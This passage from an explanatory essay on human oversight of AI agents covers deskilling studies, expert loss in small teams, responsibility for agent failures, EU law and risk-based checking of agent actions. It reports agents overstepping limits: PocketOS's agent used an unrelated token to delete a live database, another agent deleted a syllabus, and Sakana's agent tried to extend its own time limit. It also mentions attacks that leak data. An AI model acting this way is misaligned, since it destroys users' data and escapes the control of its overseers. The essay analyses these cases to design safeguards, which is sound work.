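The doctors may have lost skill, but the study only compared two periods, and other things could have changed between them. If the later patients were younger, for example, fewer would have had adenomas, and the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were just as skilled. Seasonal differences or a longer-term trend could also have lowered the rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for recorded ones. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to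 use the software for several months and then compare how all the doctors performed without it.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards, but almost all of the gain that remained afterwards disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination.

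The trial doesn't refute the Polish result. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a true rate of about 23% after the software was gone, which would be a fall nearly as large as the one in Poland. The software also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning their job, and their progress over many months could have hidden a loss of skill.

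Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the loss is real but temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when software was marking polyps for them. A doctor who searches less widely out of habit could recover after they stop using the software. That would be little help to a team whose members use agents every day, because they are more like the Polish doctors.

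Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without the software didn't decline, and doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving. Ordinary experience over that time could again have masked a loss of skill. The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse therefore rests mainly on one short observational study.

### Learning a new tool with an assistant

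People can also fail to gain a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, a software library none of them had used, with or without an AI assistant. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the library's main ideas.

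The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test and didn't finish the work significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill an overseer needs most. People without AI ran into a median of three errors while they worked and had to fix them alone, while people with AI ran into a median of one. Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors is probably how the group without AI learned more.

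The results also varied with how people used the assistant:

| What participants did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a little, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
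| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are very small. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious and might have scored well anyway. Random assignment supports the overall finding that access to AI reduced learning, but not the claim that asking questions prevents the loss.

The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show what they would know after a year of work. The assistant was a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which is now an old model but could write complete solutions to both tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because people have to think even less about what to ask, but they didn't test this.

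Evidence from ordinary practice is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compared cohorts of users and found a difference in how they practised that AI use could explain. It ruled out some other explanations, such as differences in existing skill, but didn't establish that AI was the cause.

### When only one person understands a system

A small team can lose knowledge of its system suddenly, because one departure may remove the only person who has it. Suppose each member of the invented team understands a different third of the system. If one leaves, nobody understands that third. If the old team of twelve had also split the system equally, one departure would have left a twelfth of it without an expert.

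Larger teams also find it easier to keep a second expert on everything. For two people to understand each part, each member of a team of twelve has to know a sixth of the system, compared with two-thirds in a team of three. If each person has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing all the experts on a part is 15% with one expert and about 2% with two. The 2% figure assumes that the two don't leave for the same reason, but three founders who fall out may well leave together.

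Agents make this harder because they make the system grow faster than three people can learn it. They can also leave parts of it with no expert, because the person who requested the code never studied it. An agent can explain what unfamiliar code does, so losing a team member may do less damage than it once did. But an agent can't recover a reason nobody wrote down, such as a promise to one customer that explains an odd rule in the billing code.

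### Fewer beginners

Teams have traditionally replaced experts partly by hiring beginners who learn the system from them. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior staff make up a shrinking share of technical hires at Anthropic. According to figures from their full report, quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the junior share of hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

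Anthropic tripled in size within a year, so the number of junior employees may have grown even though their share fell. If its technical staff also tripled, the number of junior employees would have doubled.

In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because they used AI, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary of the study. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company now hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

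It is less clear how far this extends beyond Anthropic. TechInformed describes a paper by two Anthropic economists that found tentative evidence of slower hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no systematic rise in unemployment there. The investment firm SignalFire (2025) reported that new graduates made up under 6% of startup hires, and that startups were hiring over 30% fewer of them than in 2019. Part of that decline came before generative AI was widely used, and SignalFire also mentions tighter budgets.

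Hochstein points out that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. A single company can avoid the problem for years by hiring experts trained elsewhere. For a very small team, though, the drop in the share of hires who are junior could mean having no beginners at all. A team of three that hired one person a year would take on a junior about every four years at Anthropic's earlier rate and every 11 years at the later one.

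### Lost skills or different ones?

Overseers may not need all the skills they are losing. Cognitive systems engineering is the study of how people work with complex machines, and Hochstein describes one of its central ideas, that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. Someone who directs agents has to specify a task precisely, design tests and judge the results. Remembering the exact wording of a command matters less, which is partly why Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz.

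AI can also help people learn. Some of the engineers Anthropic surveyed in 2025 said they had learned faster and could now work on databases or user interfaces they would once have avoided. Others worried about losing the deeper skills they needed to write and criticise code. Both groups could be right, since someone can gain a working knowledge of several fields while getting worse at the one they knew best.

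However, the newer skills may depend on the older ones. One security engineer at Anthropic described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might propose. Only someone with experience would have seen the danger. Working beside a capable system also doesn't necessarily teach people what it can do. Doctors did not keep finding more polyps after the software had shown them where to look, though Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to.

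Researchers would have to test overseers on the work they now do to tell whether their skills have declined or only changed. They could randomly assign some people to do part of their work by hand and others to delegate everything, then have both groups review faulty work from agents every few months, using their normal tools, including AI. If the people who delegated everything became worse at writing code but still found as many serious faults, they would have lost a skill they no longer needed. If they also missed more faults, their oversight would have weakened.

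The test should include faults that the AI tools miss, because a team depends on people to catch those. It should also run long enough to include people who never did the work by hand. Otherwise, a good result might show only that experienced people can rely on their old skills for a while, as Bainbridge feared.

### Keeping skill and knowledge

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The programmers who solved their own errors in Shen and Tamkin's experiment indirectly lend this some support, although they were learning something new, not maintaining an old skill. The invented team could repair by hand any serious defect it finds, but it finds little more than one a week, so each person would get this practice less than once a fortnight.

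Bainbridge recommended simulators where practice on the real system is impractical. A software team can make a simple one from its past bugs. If the invented team has collected 50 to test its AI reviewer, each member could try to find one a week without AI, skipping any they remember. This would also measure whether they are getting worse, though a year of results from one person would reveal only a large decline. Bainbridge warned that no simulator can include faults nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach people general ways to investigate problems.

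Rotation can give each part of the system a second expert. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, but mainly to protect their attention. Rotation that spreads knowledge has to be slower, because someone who moves every few days won't learn much about any part. The composite mining groups, who swapped jobs, are an encouraging precedent, though their pay also differed. Rotation would noticeably reduce the output of a team of three, since one person working in an unfamiliar area is a third of its staff.

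Written records take less effort than practice and remain available after someone leaves. They are most useful for facts that people can't learn from the code, such as why the team rejected a simpler design or which customer depends on a strange rule. Bainbridge's argument suggests that records can't replace practice, because instructions never cover every situation and a person has to understand the system to fill the gaps. An agent can draft the records, but someone who knows the system has to check them before leaving the team.

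A team can test whether its records and rotation work by having the expert on one part of the system step aside for a day. A colleague then tries to fix a fault in that part using only the records and the code, first without an agent and then with one. If the colleague gets stuck, the expert is still available to explain what was missing.

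## Who answers for work that agents did

Even a team that keeps its skills will sometimes release a serious defect, and its customers will ask who is responsible, which can mean several things. Suppose a member of the invented team approves a command without opening the list of accounts it will delete, and the agent deletes the accounts of customers who pay once a year.

Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do contributed to it. That includes the person who approved the command, whoever let the agent delete accounts, and the developers who trained the model. Moral blame is narrower because it depends on what each of them knew and could have done. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and a company can owe compensation even if none of its staff did anything wrong. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to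 someone who can question it and impose consequences. A founder may have to explain the deletion to customers even though a colleague approved it.

An agent can cause harm, but it can't be accountable in this sense. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November 2026, a Claude agent assigned to renumber pages deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. It then wrote, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." The sentence reads like an admission of guilt, but the professor could not impose a consequence that would matter to the agent.

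### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the company's live database. According to founder Jer Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a problem with login details while working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers try out changes. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

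To do this, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but anyone who held it could also delete databases. A single command took nine seconds to remove the live data and the backups in the same volume.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

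When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive actions nobody had requested. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation supports Crane's statement that the agent had such a rule in its instructions. It is weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model composes such explanations afterwards and may not be able to report what led to its choice.

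### What each company controlled

| Company | What it controlled | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Where it stored tokens, what its agent could read, whether it kept a recent backup elsewhere | Restored an old backup, helped customers, contacted lawyers |
| Cursor (coding tool) | What the tool let an agent do without approval | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement |
| Anthropic (model) | How it trained the model to deal with obstacles and risky actions | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement |
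| Railway (hosting) | What each token allowed, whether customers could undo a deletion, where it kept backups | Recovered the data and delayed deletions by 48 hours |

Any of the four could probably have prevented the loss, so all of them were causally responsible. How much blame each deserves is harder to settle.

Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway, and leaves the model's responsibility for later. PocketOS used what Crane considered the best model available and gave it explicit safety rules, as the vendors advise. Cursor's documentation advertises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop an agent from damaging live systems, and a customer who relies on an advertised safeguard has a fairly good excuse when it fails. Crane also lists earlier cases in which Cursor's agents ignored instructions to stop. These cases suggest that Cursor should have known about the risk, although its customers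 could have read about them too. But Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask for approval before running commands. Cursor deserves much more of the blame if its tool ran the command despite such a setting.

Railway accepted part of the criticism. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, while a program that sent the same request deleted it at once. Railway has since added the delay for programs.

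Crane writes that Railway gave customers no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose. Even the narrowest kind, which covered a single environment, might not have helped, because a token for managing web domains probably had to cover the live environment, where the database was.

PocketOS could also have limited the damage without predicting anything about AI, since a tired employee with the same token could have done the same harm. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane complains that this warning was hard to find, but some of PocketOS's customers couldn't operate without its software, which was a strong reason to keep a recent backup elsewhere.

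Anthropic's share of the responsibility is the hardest to assess. A developer can make a model less likely to take destructive shortcuts, but it can't see which access tokens a customer has left in a file. One incident doesn't show how often the model takes such shortcuts, or whether Anthropic could have made them rarer with reasonable effort.

Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), reports that many people online sided against Crane.

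### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. He pointed out that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to say that any one of them is morally responsible for it. People often respond by blaming whoever is in charge, or the whole organisation. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. If only the organisation is responsible, for example, its most careless member is no more to blame than its most careful one. He preferred to ask what each person had caused and whether they had acted willingly.

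Describing a failure more precisely makes it easier to identify who is responsible. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) uses the example of an oil spill. It may be impossible to name one person who caused all the environmental damage, but possible to name someone who skipped a usual safety precaution when drilling the well. Likewise, nobody can name a single person who lost three months of bookings, but PocketOS could say who decided not to keep a recent backup outside Railway.

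Thompson acknowledges that this approach has a limit. A large failure can do far more harm than the people involved could fairly answer for, even if we add up all their faults. Leaving a token in a file is a small, common mistake, but in this case it disrupted many other businesses. Thompson therefore recommends naming people in advance whose job is to look for weaknesses in how an organisation works and get them corrected. If they neglect that job, we know whom to blame, however many people contributed to the failure.

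Investigators also need to record who did what. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for conclusions such as "information was not shared", from which reformers could not tell whose job to redesign. A software team would make the same mistake if it recorded that a faulty change went out without review, but not who could have reviewed it or whether they had time.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

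Even a careful investigation might find nobody who deserves blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn would make such cases increasingly common. In one example, an elevator system adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the company loses money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings while in use.

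For someone who oversees AI agents, the argument goes like this:

1. A person deserves blame for harm only if they controlled what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The overseer didn't control the agent's individual steps and couldn't have known that one of them would do harm.
3. Therefore the overseer is not to blame.
4. The companies that made the model and the tool couldn't have predicted that step either.
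5. Therefore nobody is to blame.

Matthias didn't think closer supervision would solve the problem, because it is often impossible or too expensive. If every diagnostic machine came with an expert to check it, for example, nobody would need the machine. Likewise, the invented team's agents save so much labour partly because nobody reads most of their work.

Premise 1 is too strict if it requires control and knowledge at the moment of harm. A driver who falls asleep has no control when the car leaves the road, but is to blame for setting out exhausted. Ignorance is not always an excuse either. Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that exact mistake, because some kinds of mistake are common enough that any competent official should take precautions against them.

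Premise 2 leaves out the choices people make before an agent starts. The invented team decides how many agents to run, what they can access and whether unread work goes to users. If the team knows that roughly four serious defects a week go out in unread changes, not knowing which changes contain them is no excuse. Matthias would object that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help assign responsibility. But people often blame employers for statistical risks. They would blame an employer who removed the guard from a saw, even though the employer couldn't know which worker the saw would injure or when.

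The companies in premise 4 can also foresee a kind of failure without predicting each case. Passi and Singh describe how Sakana AI limited the running time of its research agent's experiments in 2024, and the agent tried to change the code to extend the limit when experiments took too long. Developers have therefore known for some time that agents may try to get around an obstacle. Matthias accepted that a manufacturer could be responsible for selling elevators without properly warning about their dangers, which is close to Crane's complaint about Cursor.

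The best reply to the gap argument is that delegating more than one can check is itself blameworthy. The overseer may have been unable to catch the error, but chose to be in that position. This reply is convincing for a team that could have worked out how much it could check, was free to run fewer agents, and took a risk that the benefits didn't justify. It is much less convincing for an employee whose manager demands 100 changes a week.

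If a team took only reasonable risks, there may be nobody to blame for the harm its agents cause. Suppose the team reads every change that could do lasting damage, keeps tested backups, and lets only easily reversible changes through unread. A harmful defect could still get past it. Some accidents were nobody's fault long before AI. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm. Society bears the cost of such accidents, for instance through insurance, without looking for a culprit.

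Under this reply, blame also depends on the risk people took, not on how it turned out. If two teams release the same number of unread changes to their payment systems and only one loses customers' money, that team owes its customers compensation, but its members behaved no worse than the other team's.

Finding someone to blame may leave other questions unanswered. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish the gap in blame from three other responsibility gaps. People may be unable to explain a system's behaviour to those it affects, public bodies may be unable to account for it to citizens, and the people who build or use it may not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or may be unable to fulfil it. A founder might accept the blame for a billing error and still be unable to tell a customer why it happened, because nobody on the team understood the code.

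### When the nearest person takes the blame

People can easily misuse the idea of culpable delegation by saying "you chose to use the agent" to whoever was nearest when it failed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this, in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. Elish's research covered the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France Airbus in 2009. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

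Passi and Singh believe users of AI agents are at risk of this. They quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent, which assured users that "you're always in control" because they could approve important actions and interrupt the agent. They recommend that companies assign oversight only to people with enough time, training, authority and expertise, and that companies secure the right to see the records of an incident and have it independently reviewed. Those records can protect overseers, because without them the overseer's approval may be the only cause anyone can find.

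Crane fits Elish's description in part. As a founder with no say in how Railway designed its tokens or how Anthropic trained its model, Crane should not take all the blame for what those companies did. But PocketOS controlled where it kept the token and how it backed up its data, so it is fair to blame the company for those choices.

To avoid creating crumple zones, we should ask who could have changed the conditions that made a failure likely, not only who was closest to it. If a junior employee has 100 changes to approve each week and eight hours to read them, most of the blame for a missed defect belongs to whoever set that workload.

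### Fewer people, clearer responsibility?

A smaller team might make it easier to see who is responsible. In a larger team, the people who planned, wrote and reviewed a change can each blame the others when it fails. In a team of three, one person has often both directed the agent and approved the result. The opposite view is that this responsibility is in name only, because the person named on a change couldn't have known what was in it.

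In the invented team, accountability is clear because each of the 300 weekly changes can have an owner who must explain what went wrong. But blaming the owner for missing a particular defect is often unfair, because nobody has time to read most of their changes. Blame for releasing changes unread is easier to place, because three people made that decision, perhaps in one conversation. In a large company, it might have emerged from the choices of several managers over several years.

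When agents take over colleagues' work, some of the people who influence that work are outside the team, because the agents' behavior depends partly on the companies that supply the model, the tool and the hosting. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that responsibility is fragmented among the many people involved in building and using an agent, and that requiring suppliers to disclose information doesn't adequately solve this. A founder can ask a colleague why they approved a change and expect an answer that day, but a supplier may take longer. Crane was still waiting after 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data.

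### Does accountability make people check?

Experiments suggest that whether accountability prevents errors depends on what people have to answer for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested students in a flight simulation. Those who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the errors that automation bias produces. Accountability for other things, such as how quickly they responded, did not have this benefit. A manager who asks people to explain missed defects is therefore more likely to get careful reviews than one who asks them to explain delays.

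The effect of accountability is less certain for professionals. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested airline pilots and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it, and they made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they analysed the data afterwards, and it may simply mean that careful pilots feel more accountable. Pilots might also respond less than students to an experimenter's demands because they already have to answer for their decisions at work.

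The students had accurate instruments to consult, so they could catch a mistake with a little more effort. Feeling accountable can't help reviewers catch mistakes in changes they have no time to read.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which develop an AI system or have it developed, and deployers, which use one. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months.

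Article 14 requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two qualified people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate. Separate checks can still miss the same error, for instance if the image is blurred.

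These duties don't apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The earlier date is for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, for example in education or hiring. The later one is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Even then, the high-risk rules will not cover many small teams. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that edits code for car rental bookings. The Act also sets no maximum number of agents per person and no minimum time for a check, so a deployer has to judge for itself whether three people can effectively oversee 30 agents.

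The Act also does not decide who must compensate the victims of a failure. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, and not for the loss of data they use professionally. A European company in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contracts or on general negligence law.

### Can oversight rules protect bad systems?

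*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and finds evidence that people can't do the overseeing the policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies can therefore make things worse by making faulty systems look legitimate. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its decisions, and then blame that official when the algorithm fails. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that their planned oversight works. The public would review this case before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

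Defenders of the EU rules can reply that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a provider can't comply just by adding a person. If nobody can oversee a high-risk system effectively, the provider has broken the law. A human overseer also gives people someone to appeal to, and may prevent some harm even while missing a lot.

This reply depends on enforcement. About 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that they could have refused. A provider could present the same kind of approval request as human oversight unless a regulator asked how many dangerous commands people stop. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to agents, because developers intend agents to work largely without people.

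Green studied government algorithms, but the criticism may be even stronger for agents. An official who reviews a risk score has one result to question, while someone who oversees an agent may have to follow hundreds of steps. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with Article 14, because regulators could use that evidence to decide whether a provider has made effective oversight possible.

### Who should pay?

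Some legal writers want to settle who answers for an agent before anything goes wrong. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that existing technical standards can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that links every agent to an identified person or company. Machine-readable legal documents would set out what the agent may do, software would check its actions against these documents as the agent works, and the owner could revoke the agent's authority at any time.

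Registration would have made little difference to PocketOS, since everyone knew whose agent had deleted the data. Checking the agent's actions could have helped, but only if somebody had written a rule that covered the deletion. Blycha and colleagues list writing such rules among the limits of their proposal, which they have not yet tested in practice.

Existing law rules out some excuses. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha and colleagues argue that companies can no longer claim that they couldn't foresee an agent exceeding its instructions, because enough incidents have been published to warn them. The legal test is generally whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Thompson answers the excuse of ignorance in much the same way.

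Model developers' duties to the public are less clear. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

Blycha and colleagues also leave open whether deployers should face strict liability, under which they would pay for harm their agents cause even if nobody was at fault. Victims wouldn't have to prove what an overseer knew, and a team would have a financial reason to run no more agents than it could check or insure. But three people using agents can cause more damage than their company could pay for. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could also deter companies from using agents if they have no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

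If only deployers had to pay, suppliers would have less reason to fix problems, even those they can fix more cheaply than deployers can. Each Railway customer could have protected itself by keeping a separate backup, but Railway protected all of them from instant deletion by changing its own system once.

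## Choosing what people must check

A team with limited review time has to decide which agent actions most need a person's attention. The invented team's 24 weekly review hours are enough to read 96 of its 300 changes, so reviewing a harmless text edit leaves less time to check a database deletion. Even with more people, the team shouldn't try to check everything, because, as Passi and Singh point out, agents lose much of their practical value if someone has to review every action.

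### Five properties of an action

The value of a check depends partly on how likely the action is to be wrong, but five other questions matter too:

- Severity: how much damage could a mistake do?
- Reversibility: how fully could the team undo it, and at what cost?
- Speed of harm: would the damage happen before anyone could step in?
- Ease of verification: how long does it take to tell a right action from a wrong one, and could a program do it?
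- Novelty: how different is this from work the agents have already done correctly?

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a similar list to decide how far AI systems should build, defend and test software by themselves, but with exposure to attackers in place of novelty. A team whose agents read emails or web pages from strangers should consider both factors.

The five properties can point in different directions for the same action:

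| | Text edit | Database deletion | Payment | Wider permissions for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually low | High | Depends on the amount | Potentially very high |
| Reversibility | Full, if an earlier version exists | Depends on a recent, separate backup | Depends on the recipient | Easy to restore the setting, but not to undo what agents did with it |
| Speed of harm | Starts when someone relies on the text | Seconds | Minutes to days | Starts when an agent uses the new access |
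| Ease of verification | Easy | Hard without seeing which records will go | Easy with an invoice to compare | Easy to see the change, hard to foresee its effects |
| Novelty | Usually low | Varies | High for a new recipient | High, if such changes are rare |

Agents can make most text edits without approval. The exceptions depend on what the text is for. For example, one wrong digit on a page about drug doses could injure someone.

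A person should approve a deletion before it happens, because nobody can step in once it starts. That person may not need to check all of it. With the inactive accounts, for example, the main things to check are the definition of "inactive" and the number of accounts. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) applies a similar idea to reviewing scientific papers. It divides a review into ten aspects and directs people to those on which the AI's assessment is least certain.

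A program can compare most payments with approved invoices, leaving people to check new recipients and large sums. The team also needs a limit on the daily total, because an agent could otherwise send $10,000 in 50 payments of $200, each too small to require a person's review.

A person should approve every change to the agents' own permissions, and agents should have no means of making these changes themselves. A change can make every later action more dangerous. This risk is easy to underestimate because nothing happens at first and anyone can restore the old setting in seconds.

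### Sorting actions into risk classes

A team can make these decisions in advance by sorting actions into classes and choosing a check for each class. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines five classes based on reversibility alone. The lowest covers actions that only read data, and the highest includes sending messages to outsiders. An action counts as fully restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state alone, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Tools the system doesn't recognise go into the highest class.

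The main weakness of this method is that people can put an action in the wrong class. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. Sufi then rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and chose the same class as the draft for only 75 and a higher class for 67. This shows that even someone who helped to design the classes could apply them inconsistently, though it doesn't show which label was right. Some of the disagreements were about whether outsiders might see a change and who could undo it.

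Actions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent may need to read customer records and send emails, but an email sent after it reads the records could leak them. Waghmare and Sufi's system therefore treats sending data out as riskier once an agent has read something. They applied this rule to recordings of earlier agent runs, 29 of which contained a successful attack that they could trace to a particular action. Under this rule, the system would have requested approval for that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

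A request for approval protects the team only if the person refuses it. In 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have produced 1,904 requests. That is only nine more than the simpler rule would have produced, but still enough to tire people.

The share of cases a team should send to people also depends on how well those people check them. *READY or Not* (2026) tests policies that pass some of an agent's cases to human reviewers to reach a required level of reliability. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases sent to people rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. Of the 496 policies, 311 sent every case to people. Reviewers' mistakes count toward the errors the target allows, so the agent can handle fewer cases alone. A team that overestimates its reviewers will therefore leave too many cases unchecked, while a realistic estimate may show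 that its agents save less work than it hoped.

### What a random sample can show

Random sampling doesn't depend on anyone judging risk correctly, because every change has the same chance of a check. Suppose the invented team reads 30 of its 300 weekly changes and, unrealistically, finds every defect in them. Six of the 300 are defective. The chance that the sample contains none of the six is

(270/300) × (269/299) × (268/298) × (267/297) × (266/296) × (265/295) ≈ 0.53

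The sample therefore has about a 47% chance of including at least one defective change. On average it includes 0.6 defective changes, and the other 5.4 go out unread.

Sampling gives even less protection against a single disaster. If one of this week's 300 changes would destroy the company's data, a sample of 30 has a 10% chance of including it. To raise that to 95%, the team would have to read 285 changes.

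The same sample is much better at measuring quality. In a year, the team would read 1,560 changes and find about 31 defects, enough to estimate a 2% defect rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. If a new model doubled the rate, the team would find about 16 defects a quarter instead of eight. Common defects recur, so the team can learn about those outside the sample from the ones in it. But the sample might contain no sign of a once-in-ten-years disaster before the week it happens.

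Reviewers miss some defects, so the estimate will usually be too low. The sample takes 7.5 of the team's 24 review hours. If the team spends another 15 hours reading 60 changes in its high-risk classes, 210 changes will still go unread, and mistakes in those need to be tolerable. The team should draw some of its sample from the low-risk classes to find out whether they are in fact low-risk.

### Limits on unfinished work

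A team can also limit work in progress so that agents don't produce work faster than people can check it. The limit caps the number of changes that can wait for review. Once it is reached, agents can't start another change until someone reviews one.

Suppose the invented team insists on reading every change. It can read 96 a week while its agents produce 300, so without a limit the queue grows by 204 a week and passes 800 within a month. If the team caps the queue at 19, the average wait is the queue length divided by the weekly reading rate, which is 19/96 of a week, or about one working day.

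The drawback is that agents with the capacity for 300 changes produce only 96 and sit idle about two-thirds of the time. Idle agents may cost little if the team pays only for what it uses, but the lost output could matter a lot. The team could recover much of that output by exempting easily reversible changes from checking.

People can undermine the limit by approving changes too quickly to clear the queue. Agents can unintentionally undermine it by packing more edits into each change, so the limit should account for size. An urgent security fix could also get stuck behind trivial changes, so a team could keep one place in the queue free for emergencies. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, recommend stronger authorisation for actions with greater consequences, but add that its design must account for the harm delay can cause.

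### Actions that need a person

For the most dangerous actions, a team can withhold the permission an agent would need. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website where agents submit all their work as proposed edits in a fixed format and can't write to the live database or publish a page. Withholding access is stronger than telling agents to ask first, because an agent that ignores or misunderstands an instruction still lacks the access.

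An agent may be able to get around a limit on its actions, as PocketOS's agent did with a token it found. A team should therefore use the agent's account to attempt each forbidden action on a test copy of the system. It should also search the files the agent can read for passwords and tokens.

A strict limit can also slow work so much that people remove it. If agents make 20 requests a week and each waits two hours for an answer, the team loses 40 agent hours a week. Permissions don't prevent mistakes made with legitimate access, such as the one in the fruit-fly analysis.

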